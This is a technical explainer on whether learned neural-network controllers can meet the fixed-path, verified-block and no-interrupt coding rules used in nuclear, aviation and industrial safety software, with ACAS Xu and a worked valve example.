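# Fixed, verifiable execution for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

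## Learned controllers and the three restrictions

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine or plant and computes what its valves, motors or control surfaces should do next. Engineers have traditionally written controllers rule by rule or derived them from a physical model. In a learned controller, training on data or in simulation instead sets the relation between inputs and outputs. A learned controller is usually a neural network, a function built from many weighted sums.

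Software that shuts down a reactor or moves an aircraft's control surfaces often has to meet restrictions that engineers devised for hand-written programs. Typically the program must run the same steps in the same order every time, be built only from previously verified parts, and run without interruption by other code. It is not obvious whether a learned controller can meet these restrictions, or how much safer it would be if it did.

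### The control cycle

A digital controller works in a loop called a control cycle, in which it reads its inputs, computes, and writes its outputs at a fixed interval. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues from the particle physics laboratory, describes this loop in the usual notation. At time step t, the controller receives a measurement y_t from the sensors and a reference value r_t, such as the temperature the operators want. It computes a control action u_t = κ(r_t, y_t, t), where κ is the control policy, the rule that turns measurements into actions. The action changes the state of the plant, the sensors measure the new state, and the next cycle begins. A network that serves as κ therefore influences its own later inputs, so the effect of a wrong output may fade or grow over the following cycles.

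The length of the cycle also limits how much the controller can compute. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a system that must finish all its computation within one second, when the next piece of advice is due. A controller that takes 1.2 seconds has failed, even if its answer is correct.

### Safety functions and ordinary control

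Fink and colleagues use two examples to distinguish functional requirements from safety requirements. "The temperature should stabilise around 30 °C" is a functional requirement, and "The temperature must never go above 60 °C" is a safety requirement. An ordinary control system meets the first by adjusting the cooling slightly in each cycle. A protection system may enforce the second. It can sit idle for months, and its only purpose is to shut the process down if the temperature climbs too high. A safety function is one that must work to bring the plant to a safe state or keep it there.

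Nuclear regulators make this distinction more formally. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a consensus document from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software known as the Common Position, defines a safety system as one that assures the safe shutdown of the reactor or the removal of residual heat from its core, or that limits the consequences of foreseeable disturbances and of the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. The regulators call other systems that are important to safety "safety related". They also recommend making only modest reliability claims for complex control systems and using low-complexity protection systems to reduce risk as much as necessary.

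A learned controller could be used for ordinary control or for protection. The CERN review lists a neural network that imitates an optimising controller for cooling towers, and another that steers particle beams after trial-and-error training. Both appear to be ordinary control. If such a network fails, a separate protection system can still catch the failure, provided that the two are independent. A network that performs the safety function itself has no backup unless the designers add one, and the restrictions on software constrain it most. Protection systems also act so rarely that operating experience builds up slowly, so evidence from design, analysis and testing matters more.

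### Training, inference and frozen parameters

A feedforward neural network, the kind that matters most here, passes numbers in one direction through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer before by a set of weights, adds the products together, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. In the layers between input and output (the hidden layers) the unit then applies a non-linear step to the sum. The commonest in small networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

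ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. This slight non-linearity is necessary because layers of weighted sums with nothing in between would reduce algebraically to a single weighted sum. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_{i−1} holds the values of the previous layer, W_i the weights and B_i the biases. The output layer commonly omits the ReLU.

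Training is the search for good weights and biases. Julian and colleagues began with random parameters, and the network performed poorly. The training program used a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs were from the target values, computed how the loss would change with each parameter, and shifted every parameter slightly in the direction that reduced the loss. Their largest network went through the training data 1,200 times over four days on a machine with four graphics processors. After training, it still ranked a different action first than its target did at 2.02% of the points.

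Inference is one run of the trained network from input to output. It uses only the multiplications, additions and ReLUs of the formula above, with no target values, loss or adjustment. One run of that large network took about 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer.

Training starts from random numbers, so two training runs will generally produce different networks. However, engineers can train and test the network before it is used in the plant, then release it with frozen parameters, meaning weights and biases that no longer change in use. Each control cycle then runs only inference, which evaluates a fixed formula with fixed constants. If a controller continues to learn in service, the program running today may differ from the one engineers examined last month.

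Frozen parameters are data in that a program loads them as a list of numbers. They are also software, at least under the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's definition, which covers all data that determine how the system calculates. Calling them software seems right because a neural network's code for the weighted sums is short and nearly the same for every application, and almost all differences in behavior between controllers come from the weights.

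### Three restrictions on how a program runs

The wording and force of the restrictions vary between rule books, but in plain words they amount to the following.

The program follows one fixed execution path, so each cycle executes the same instructions in the same order, whatever the sensor readings. Most software branches, running one piece of code if a pressure is high and another if it is low, and a loop may run three times on one occasion and three hundred on the next. This restriction gives reviewers a single path to inspect, where ordinary code might have thousands, and should make the running time vary much less.

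Engineers build the program by connecting reusable function blocks. A function block is a unit of software with defined inputs, outputs and behaviour, such as an adder, a limiter or a comparison with a threshold. One team verifies each block thoroughly once, and other teams then use it in their own control programs. Reviewers of a new program can rely on that verification and concentrate on the connections and settings.

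The program contains no custom code, and nothing interrupts it. Custom code is code written for one application, without the verification record of a standard block. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor suspend the running program to run other code, for example when a message arrives. Because the signal can come between almost any two instructions, there are soon more possible orders of events than a test campaign could try. The usual alternative is to read every input once per cycle and make the cycle short enough that no important event can begin and end between two readings.

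These restrictions limit how a program executes and don't specify what it should output, such as how far a valve should open at a given temperature. They might still help show that the outputs are right, because a program with one path and a few well-understood parts is easier to analyse. There is some reason to expect this for hand-written code, since a reviewer can compare each rule with the requirement it implements. Whether it also holds for a program whose behaviour comes from trained weights is an open question.

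### A valve controller small enough to compute by hand

A toy example makes the restrictions easier to test. Suppose that a controller sets a cooling valve, that training has produced the network below, and that the engineers have frozen its parameters. (The weights are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic; real training would hardly deliver them.)

The network has two inputs. The temperature deviation x1 is positive when the plant is warmer than it should be, and x2 is the rate at which the temperature is changing, positive when it is rising. After scaling, both lie between −1 and 1. There is one hidden layer with two ReLU units, and the output u is the valve command, where a larger u opens the valve further and zero leaves it shut:

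h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

u = h1 + h2

If a plant is too warm and slowly getting warmer, with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the sums are 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Both are positive, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged as h1 = 0.7 and h2 = 0.3. Adding these gives the valve command, u = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, which completes one inference.

If the plant is too cool instead, with x1 = −0.5 and the same x2 = 0.2, the sums are −0.3 and −0.7. Both ReLUs return zero, so u is zero and the valve stays shut. The controller behaves as one would want in both cases.

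In its general form, the network has nine parameters: four weights into the hidden layer, two weights into the output, and three biases, which are zero here. Each control cycle needs two sums, two ReLUs and one final addition.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems developed to improve on the one that large commercial aircraft carry today. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, gives researchers a standard case for realistic comparison. In a two-aircraft encounter, its horizontal logic selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. This is a safety function by any reasonable reading, because the system exists only to prevent collisions.

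The developers of ACAS Xu modelled encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty instead of writing the logic as rules. They computed a score offline for each advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a very large table. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. On board, the computer looks up the nearest entry and selects the advisory with the best score.

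The difficulty was the table's size, which Julian and colleagues put at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the table by a factor of 180 left 120 million situations with five scores each, which still took more than 2 gigabytes. Modern memory holds that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and they judged that older, already certified equipment would need something below about 120 megabytes. So they trained a neural network to approximate the table. A single large network took only 2.4 megabytes but needed fifty times as long as a table lookup. One advisory could require hundreds of inferences within one second, because there could be up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states due to imperfect sensors.

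Their remedy was to split the task among 45 small networks, of which only one runs for any given state. There are nine networks for each of the five possible previous advisories, one for each interval of the time until loss of vertical separation. With those two quantities settled by the choice of network, five inputs remain. In the version that Katz and colleagues describe, each network has 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total, and 5 outputs, one score per advisory. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, confirm that the 300 units come as 50 in each layer. (The array in the 2018 paper is slightly narrower, with 45 units per layer.)

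These figures determine the size of the program. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights, the next five have 50 × 50 each, and the output layer has 50 × 5. With 305 biases added to these 13,000 weights, each network has 13,305 parameters. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks fit in about 2.4 megabytes. One inference takes 13,000 multiplications and 300 ReLUs, compared with two ReLUs in the valve controller. The kind of computation is the same, but there is too much of it for a reviewer to check by hand.

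The networks performed well on average in simulation. Over 10 million encounters, Julian and colleagues' final array had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table, and it ran about 3% faster. But it reversed the direction of its advice more often, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulating millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and this gap led Katz and colleagues to use the networks as a test case for mathematical proof.

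The networks were a research proposal from the start. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype, and in 2018 Julian and colleagues described the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics as unprecedented. Boniol and colleagues report that the logic used in operation still relies on certified lookup tables. Work on the idea continues, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a hybrid in which part of the original table backs up the network.

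## What design rules for critical software require

The three restrictions are shorthand for longer, more careful rules. This section starts with the nuclear version because the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software sets out its rules clause by clause and often gives the reason. The task force consists of eleven regulators and technical support organisations from nine countries. In its Common Position, "shall" marks a clause that all members agree on, and "should" marks a practice that most of them support. The document is neither a standard nor a regulation. The task force accepts that other practices may suffice in certain cases, but expects them to be difficult to justify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is not a member, but it has published the 2022 revision as a technical reference for changes to its own guidance.

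### Why simple code is easier to check

Besides reading the code, engineers check it mainly through static analysis and testing. In static analysis, a tool examines the program without running it and tries to establish facts about every possible run, such as that the program never reads past the end of a list. In testing, engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with values they worked out beforehand.

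Complicated code is harder to analyse and test, and ordinary processors make it easy to write. A program can calculate the address of its next instruction, or of the data it needs, and an analysis tool may then be unable to determine that address. Testing software on a few inputs does not show that it will work on the others. A program that responds correctly at 59 °C and 61 °C may still fail at 60 °C, whereas a steel beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry nine, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer the rest. The task force therefore asks verifiers to justify how much testing they do, and asks programmers to write code that needs fewer test cases.

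### The coding rules

The central rule is that code shall, as much as possible, "run in a direct and fixed sequence pattern". The table lists the main parts of this rule and several related rules, along with their benefits.

| Rule in the Common Position | What it limits | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No computed branching, and no branching into loops, modules or subroutines | Jumps to an address that the program works out as it runs | A tool can list every instruction that may come next |
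| No dynamic instruction changes | Programs that rewrite their own instructions | The code under review is the code that runs |
| No recursion, unless it gives simpler code | Subroutines that call themselves | A tool can bound the memory that subroutine calls need |
| A maximum depth for nested loops, and no changes to a loop's control variable inside the loop | Loops that alter their own count | A reader can see how often a loop repeats |
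| No dynamic storage allocation | Requests for memory while the program runs | No such request can fail during operation |
| Arrays of fixed length, and no dynamic computation of indexes | Lists that grow, and positions that depend on data | A tool can check that every access stays inside the array |
| Little state kept between cycles | Dependence on earlier inputs | Fewer test cases, and tests that engineers can repeat |
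| Fixed-point arithmetic by default | Floating-point numbers | Exact addition in any order |
| Provably correct compiler optimisation | Automatic rewriting of the program for speed | Findings about the source code hold for the machine code |

The task force justifies its rules on control flow and arrays by the needs of static analysis and testing. It gives no reasons for its rules on memory allocation and fixed-point arithmetic, though reasons are easy to think of.

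A running program keeps the temporary values of each active subroutine on a stack, a reserved stretch of memory. In recursion, a subroutine calls itself, and each call adds another layer to the stack. If the number of calls depends on the data, nobody can say in advance whether the stack will overflow. Without recursion, an engineer can follow the longest chain of calls and add up the memory it needs. For safety systems, the task force also requires a stated limit on how deeply subroutine calls may be nested.

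With dynamic storage allocation, a program requests memory as it runs and releases it later. A request can fail after months of normal operation because the program has not released old memory or because the free memory is split into pieces too small to use. This fault would be especially undesirable in a protection system that has been idle all that time. Engineers can prevent it by determining all memory use before the program starts.

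The ban on dynamic computation of indexes is probably aimed at array positions that depend on measurements. Taken literally, it would also exclude a loop that steps through an array one element at a time, since the loop calculates each position as it goes. The regulators can hardly intend that, because they allow loops and give rules for writing them. The lookup tables that ACAS Xu uses in operation do depend on measurements, since the computer converts the state of the encounter into a position in the table. A network's loops over its weights, by contrast, visit the same positions in every run.

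The rule on state affects testing most directly. If the output depends only on the present inputs, an engineer can repeat a test at any time and should get the same result. A program that carries eight on/off flags from one cycle to the next has up to 256 internal states, and a tester has to put it in the right one before applying the inputs. Some memory may be unavoidable. For example, the valve controller's second input is the rate at which the temperature changes, and a program that calculates this rate has to remember an earlier reading. The task force therefore asks designers to minimise retained state rather than eliminate it.

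### Arithmetic and the compiler

In fixed-point arithmetic, the computer stores a number as an integer and the programmer chooses the value of one unit. Suppose one unit is 1/256. The valve controller's inputs x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2 become 128 and 51, because 0.2 × 256 is 51.2 and the computer drops the fraction. The two hidden units give 128 + 51 = 179 and 128 − 51 = 77. Their sum is 256, a valve command of exactly 1.0. The rounding error in x2 cancels because x2 is added in one hidden unit and subtracted in the other. Rounding errors will seldom cancel this way in larger networks. The task force requires programmers to document how they convert real quantities to fixed-point numbers and to justify the accuracy.

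A floating-point number includes its own scale, as in scientific notation. It can cover a far wider range than a fixed-point number, but the result of a sum may depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot distinguish 100,000,001 from 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fixed-point addition gives the same answer in either order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest integer available. The regulators allow floating-point arithmetic where developers can demonstrate that it contributes to safety. The hardware and software that perform it then also need suitable qualification.

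A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler may also reorder or remove steps to make the program faster. Reviewers mostly read the source code, so their conclusions depend on the translation being correct. The Common Position requires that any optimisation be provably correct, and recommends that safety systems avoid the optimisation options. Developers must also use one version of the compiler for all the code for a given processor. If they change versions, they must retest the affected software unless they can show that the machine code is identical.

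### What the wording still permits

These rules do not require single-path execution, the first of the three restrictions. The phrase "as much as possible" allows exceptions, and several clauses cover code that branches. Programmers may use a switch statement, which selects one of several pieces of code according to a value, if they cover every alternative explicitly and handle the default case. They "should" avoid leaving a loop early, but this is only a recommendation and has an exception for error conditions.

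Other clauses almost require branches. The task force requires defensive programming, in which the program checks its own values and the state of the plant. If a valve can only be open or closed, the program must allow it time to move and then confirm that it has reached one of those positions. If a calculation produces a value outside its permitted range, the program must report an exception. The simplest way to write such a check is an "if" statement with separate code for the failure.

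Developers may also use interrupts, but only if "they lead to a significant simplification". They must prove that they have used and masked the interrupts correctly. Masking means temporarily blocking interrupts while the program performs a critical operation. The hardware and software must either respond to each interrupt or mask it explicitly. If the developers cannot produce the required evidence, the task force suggests periodic sampling instead. The developers then have to establish how fast each measured quantity can change and how closely sudden events can follow one another.

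The clauses on operating systems allow several tasks to run on one processor. They require the operating system's behaviour to be predictable, analysable and verifiable, and give examples of how to achieve this, such as creating all tasks at start-up and giving each a fixed priority. The computer must also have a hardware watchdog to catch any task that never finishes. The watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm or takes protective action unless software resets it regularly. The program that resets it must run at the base level of priority, so that the resets stop if another task gets stuck and occupies the processor.

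The regulators do not prohibit new code either. They observe that the application software in a safety system is usually written for that system, though they prefer that a validated tool generate it. A team may have good reasons to insist on one path, no interrupts and no custom code, but that policy is stricter than the Common Position requires.

### Safety systems and the classes below them

The rules apply to safety systems, which the task force ranks above safety related systems and systems not important to safety. The highest class also includes software that detects failures of the safety system it is part of. Software that supplies parameters to a safety system must be of at least the same class, unless developers check the data independently by a different method or show that the supplying software cannot corrupt the system or the data. On a plain reading, this requirement would apply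 to a program that trains a network, since the weights are parameters. No one is likely to qualify a training program as a safety system, so its users would probably have to rely on one of the exceptions.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, sorts functions into categories A, B and C. Category A corresponds roughly to safety systems, and categories B and C to safety related systems. IEC 60880 (IEC, 2006), the standard for category A software, covers every stage of development from requirements to operation and is based on principles such as modularity and the verification of each phase. IEC 62138 has one chapter for category B and a less demanding one for category C. Both standards remain in use. IEC 63413 (IEC, 2026), a new standard on qualifying control platforms, draws its software requirements from the 2006 edition of IEC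 60880 and the 2018 edition of IEC 62138.

The Common Position incorporates the coding recommendations in an appendix to IEC 60880 and adds its own. Developers of a safety system may depart from the appendix if they justify each exception, but they must follow the task force's coding rules "under all circumstances".

It is unclear how much of this applies to lower safety classes. The task force lists the positions that developers may relax for safety related systems. From the coding chapter, the list includes the IEC 60880 appendix, the limit on nested subroutines, the rule that each subroutine have one entry and one exit, and the advice about compilers. The list omits the fixed-sequence rule and the ban on dynamic storage, but those two rules don't necessarily bind lower classes, because the task force has not considered whether positions outside the list apply there. A team building an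 ordinary controller for a nuclear plant would have to settle the matter with its regulator.

Most of the relaxations the task force has in mind concern the supporting evidence, such as the validation of development tools, the independence of the verification team and the amount of documentation. Even within the highest class, some requirements of IEC 60880 may be relaxed if the plant needs only modest reliability from a system, such as one failure in every ten to a hundred demands. The task force's example is airborne-radiation detectors that would isolate the reactor containment if the main protection system failed to detect a loss of coolant.

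### Aviation

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for certification. DO-178C assigns software to one of five levels according to how serious a failure would be, and sets objectives for each. The highest level, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Developers write their own coding standard and choose their own methods, but they must show that they have met the objectives.

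Many of these objectives concern requirements. Developers have to document traceability, the link from each requirement to the code that implements it and back. The Common Position also requires code to be traceable to its requirements. Under DO-178C, engineers also derive their tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the program the tests have executed. If some code has not run, the tests may be incomplete, a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

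DO-178C asks reviewers to look for problems that can arise from interrupts or from several tasks sharing a processor, including stack overflow, excessive execution time and data that one task corrupts while another is using it. It does not generally ban either practice. At the highest level, developers must also verify any compiler-generated machine code that they cannot trace directly to the source code.

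Time-partitioned operating systems, which let several programs share one aircraft computer, contrast most sharply with the nuclear rules. Such a system follows a timetable that might, for example, give flight control the first 30 milliseconds of every 100 and fuel measurement the next 20. The operating system pre-empts a program when its time is up, suspending it even in the middle of a calculation and resuming it from the same point on its next turn. ARINC 653, the common interface standard for these systems, also lets higher-priority tasks pre-empt others within a single program's share of the time. Each program has its own region of memory, so one cannot overwrite another's data.

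Such a system constantly interrupts each program, but engineers can still analyse the program because they fix the times of switches between programs in advance. They need to show that each program finishes its work in the time available to it. This suggests that safety depends on predictability, and that avoiding interrupts is only one way to achieve it.

### General industry

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and Part 3 covers software. The second edition (IEC, 2010) grades techniques by the systematic capability the software needs, a four-level measure of confidence that design mistakes will not defeat the safety function. Its table of coding techniques has much in common with the nuclear rules: no dynamic objects or unstructured control flow, and limited use of interrupts, pointers and recursion.

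These entries are recommendations, but strong ones at the higher levels. According to the software documentation *QP/C 8.1.3*, developers are expected to apply a "highly recommended" technique unless they document why it is unnecessary or why an alternative reduces the risk equally well. They must also justify in writing any use of a technique that is "not recommended". The nuclear regulators are stricter. For example, they prohibit dynamic storage outright.

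Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026, and the edition is expected to be available in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. Among the changes, IEC (2026) lists new requirements for software that developers use offline, including compilers. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), also contains an annex on keeping programs on a single computer from interfering with one another. The annex treats independence in memory and independence in time separately, much as a partitioned aircraft computer does.

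### Holzmann's ten rules

Spacecraft programmers have arrived at several of the same limits. In 2006, Holzmann, then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), proposed ten coding rules in *The Power of Ten*. He had noticed that most coding guidelines contained well over a hundred rules and had little effect on what programmers did. He wanted a list short enough to remember and precise enough for a tool to check.

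His first rule forbids recursion and instructions that let a program jump to arbitrary places. The second requires every loop to have an upper bound that a tool can prove without running the program. For a loop that should never end, such as the control cycle itself, the tool must instead prove that the loop cannot stop. His third rule forbids dynamic memory allocation after initialisation. A program without recursion has a computable limit on its stack, and if it also never requests more memory, it will always stay within what it has.

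The remaining rules make code easier for people and tools to read. A function should fit on one printed page, or about 60 lines, and the code should average at least two assertions per function. An assertion checks for a condition that should never occur, and a failed assertion must lead to a recovery action. Holzmann restricts pointers, which hold the addresses of data, because they can prevent a tool from following the flow of data. He also discourages conditional compilation, in which the compiler includes or omits code according to a setting. Ten such settings could produce 2^10, or 1,024, programs, each of which would need testing.

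Holzmann is more lenient than the nuclear regulators in two places. He lets a program allocate memory during startup, and he lets a function return early when it detects an error, where the Common Position requires a single exit in safety systems. His ten rules do not cover interrupts, floating-point arithmetic or compiler optimisation. He reports that experimental use at JPL has been encouraging but gives no figures, so the case for the rules rests mainly on the reasoning behind them. JPL later cited them in its own C coding standard.

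### Shared limits and nuclear customs

The rules agree most on memory and control flow. The nuclear regulators, IEC 61508 and Holzmann all restrict recursion, memory allocation during operation and unrestricted jumps. DO-178C serves similar ends by requiring developers to show that the stack cannot overflow and that the program finishes in time. *NUREG/CR-6463*, a set of American guidelines on programming languages for nuclear safety systems, treats predictable memory use, control flow and timing as parts of reliability. The same concerns apply to newer styles of programming. A technical report on object-oriented languages (IEC, 2025) lists dynamic objects, memory allocation and timing among the main risks.

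The standards differ more on interrupts. The Common Position and IEC 61508 discourage them, while aviation permits even routine pre-emption if engineers can bound its effects. The preference for fixed-point arithmetic and the requirement for provably correct optimisation seem more specific to the nuclear industry, as neither Holzmann's rules nor DO-178C contains an equivalent. A learned controller that uses floating-point numbers would therefore need special justification in a reactor protection system but not necessarily in an aircraft. One that allocated new memory in every control cycle would face objections in almost any safety-critical industry.

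## A single fixed path through the code

Under single-path execution, every control cycle runs the same instructions in the same order, without the exceptions that the Common Position allows. Puschner, a computer scientist in Vienna, promoted this style because it makes a program's longest running time easier to find. The style suits neural networks well because they need few branches.

*Transforming Execution-Time Boundable Code into Temporally Predictable Code* (Puschner, 2002) defines an execution path as a sequence of actions that begins with a valid set of initial values and ends at one of the program's end points. Paths separate at branches whose outcome depends on the input. A program without such a branch has only one path, even if it contains other branches. For example, a loop that always runs 50 times checks after each iteration whether to continue, but the results of those checks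 are the same in every run. *Constant-Loop Dominators for Single-Path Code Optimization* (Maroun, Schoeberl and Puschner, 2023) calls such a loop a constant loop.

### Similar properties

A program is deterministic if the same inputs and stored values always produce the same output. Most branching programs meet this condition. A thermostat program that runs one piece of code above 30 °C and another below it is deterministic, but it has two paths.

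A fixed task order sets only the sequence of reading, computing and writing within the control cycle, so each task may still branch internally. The partitioned aircraft computers described earlier fix when each program runs, but not which path it takes through its code.

Code with a single path can still vary in running time, because the same instruction can take longer when its data come from slow memory. Maroun (2024), in *Compiling for Time-Predictability and Performance*, found that straightforward conversion to single-path code does not guarantee a constant running time, and his compiler adds memory accesses to even out the differences. Graphics processors are a harder case because, according to *MultiVic* (2025), their execution model and competition for shared memory make their timing unpredictable. A program with many paths can still deliver its result after a constant delay if it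 holds the result until the longest possible running time has passed. Platzer (2022), in *Predictable and Performant Computer Architectures for Time-Critical Systems*, describes a programming language built on this idea.

### Puschner's conversion

Puschner showed that engineers can convert any well-structured program to a single path if they know the maximum number of rounds of every loop. The conversion begins with conditional statements such as "if c then x = a, else x = b". The converted program computes both a and b, and then selects one. If c is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not, the selection is

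x = c·a + (1 − c)·b

With a = 0.7, b = 0.2 and c = 1, this gives 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. The program also computes b, but multiplying by zero removes it from the result.

This formula can fail in floating-point arithmetic, which represents results such as 0/0 with a special value called NaN, "not a number". Zero times NaN is still NaN, so an invalid b would make x invalid even when the program selects a. Fixed-point numbers have no NaN and avoid the problem. Puschner instead uses a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value if a condition holds and otherwise leaves the destination unchanged. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, use bit masks. Their program turns the condition into 32 ones or 32 zeros, uses this mask to set the unwanted candidate's bits to zero, and combines the result with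 the other candidate. Both methods discard an invalid value in the unwanted candidate.

If one conditional statement is nested inside another, the program combines their conditions, so an assignment that originally required c1 and then c2 takes effect only if both hold.

Converting a loop takes two steps. First, the programmer replaces it with a counting loop that always runs the maximum number of rounds, and adds a flag that records when the original loop would have stopped. Second, the programmer makes the loop body conditional on this flag and converts that conditional statement like any other. A loop that could need three hundred rounds now always runs three hundred, even when it needs only three, and discards the results of the extra rounds.

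Function calls need similar treatment. A program compiled with Maroun's compiler calls every function it might need and passes each one an extra value. This value disables all of the function's instructions if the original program would have skipped the call.

Executing a branch that the original program would have skipped can introduce errors. For example, a program may check whether a number is zero before dividing by it. After a simple conversion it always divides, and a division by zero may stop the program. Platzer notes that this is less of a problem on processors with full predication, where every instruction carries a condition and has no effect if the condition is false. Few processors have this feature. On others, the programmer has to add protective code, such as code that replaces a zero divisor with 1 and discards the result.

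### The cost of executing every alternative

Converted code runs every alternative of a conditional statement, so the statement's worst-case time is the sum of their times, rather than roughly the time of the slowest one as in ordinary code. A loop's maximum number of iterations stays the same, but the loop now runs that many in every cycle. This matters less for a controller than for a web server, since a controller gains little from finishing early and has to meet its deadline every time.

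Puschner's example is a bubble sort, a simple program that orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. For ten numbers it has 3,628,800 paths, one for each possible order of the input. On a simulated processor, the original program took between 675 and 810 cycles. The converted program, which has only one path, always took 972 cycles, 20% more than the original's worst case.

Platzer converted a larger set of benchmark programs and compared their running times with the worst-case limits that a commercial analysis tool calculated for the originals. The converted programs typically took between half and twice those limits, and were sometimes faster because the tool overestimated the originals. Machine code grew by 20–30%. A video program took about ten times its limit because it had several lengthy alternatives, and a library version of quicksort, a normally fast sorting method, became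 unusable. Quicksort calls itself on parts of the list, and the converted version would have needed about 2 × 10^15 calls to sort 17 elements. Maroun has since improved the performance of single-path code by up to 145%, but better compilers can't make an algorithm practical when its calls multiply like this.

Puschner therefore advises programmers to choose algorithms with few branches that depend on the input, rather than convert arbitrary programs. Platzer observes that neural networks usually have no such branches, because the fixed arrangement of their layers determines which operations run.

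### The valve network in one path

The weighted sums in the valve controller need no branches. Only the two ReLUs involve a choice, and a programmer might write each as an if-statement. Two if-statements in a row give 2 × 2 = 4 possible paths through the code.

Conversion adds almost no computation here because the alternatives are the sum, which the program computes anyway, and the constant zero. On a processor with a max instruction, the whole inference consists of an addition, a subtraction, two max instructions and a final addition. The program executes these five instructions in the same order for every input.

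The compiler ultimately determines whether the code follows a single path. Tyvodar and colleagues wrote the ReLU as an ordinary one-line choice in C++ for a common microcontroller, and the compiler produced a conditional move at every optimisation level. When they wrote the limiting steps of more complex functions in the same style, the running time still varied with the input, so they switched to bit masks and inspected the machine code. They warn that optimising the whole program at once may reintroduce branches. A team that claims a single path should therefore check the machine code.

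The four cases have not gone away, however. An activation pattern records which ReLUs are on, meaning that they pass on a positive sum, and which are off. Each pattern gives the valve controller a different formula:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Valve command | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | u = 2·x1 | x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.2 gives u = 1.0 |
| On | Off | u = x1 + x2 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5 gives u = 0.5 |
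| Off | On | u = x1 − x2 | x1 = 0, x2 = −0.5 gives u = 0.5 |
| Off | Off | u = 0 | x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0.2 gives u = 0 |

In the third row, the controller opens the cooling valve halfway even though the plant is at the right temperature and getting cooler. Both the four-path and single-path programs have this fault, because conversion preserves every output. The faulty case has its own path through the code in the four-path program, but in the single-path program it is distinguished only by the signs of the sums, which determine whether the max instruction returns each sum or zero.

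### From 2^300 paths to one

If a programmer writes each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network as an if-statement, the program has up to 2^300 paths, or about 2 × 10^90, whereas it has only one path if each ReLU is a max instruction.

The number of activation patterns also has an upper limit of 2^300, which conversion does not change. *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on proving properties of networks, explains that once the pattern is fixed, the entire network reduces to a single affine transformation, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore a collection of affine transformations, each of which applies in its own region of the input space.

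Most of the 2^300 patterns can never occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give a geometric reason. In a network with two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Ten lines could in principle yield 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of sides, but they cut the plane into at most 56 regions. For deeper networks with many more units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick estimate that the average number of patterns is at most about

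(number of units)^(number of inputs) / (number of inputs)!

With 300 units and 5 inputs, this is 300^5 / 120, or about 2 × 10^10. The estimate is a heuristic for networks with random weights, but in experiments on image-recognition networks, the count in two-dimensional slices of the input space changed little during training. The estimate is not a limit on any particular trained network, so the real figure for ACAS Xu could be higher or lower. If the estimate is roughly right, a reviewer who spent one second on each rule would need more than 600 years.

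A program can search for the patterns that occur. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that starts in one region, flips one unit at a time, and checks whether any input produces the new pattern. In the worst case, it has to check all 2^M patterns for M units. Restricting the search to a small range of inputs leaves fewer patterns to check, because many units stay on or off throughout that range.

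The number of paths is therefore a poor measure of how many rules a learned controller follows. A single run executes every instruction of the converted program but uses only one activation pattern, so the usual measures of test coverage are mostly uninformative.

### Which models can keep to one path

Engineers can give most learned models a single path, but the price varies widely.

| Model | What varies with the input | Price of a single path |
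|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward or convolutional network | Only steps such as ReLU | Almost none |
| Recurrent network with a fixed number of steps | Only the non-linear steps | Almost none, though the network keeps state |
| Decision tree | The route through the tree | Small or very large, depending on the method |
| Network with early exit | How many layers run | All the time that early exit would save |
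| Network that routes inputs to experts | Which parts of the network run | Running every expert, or input-dependent memory addresses |
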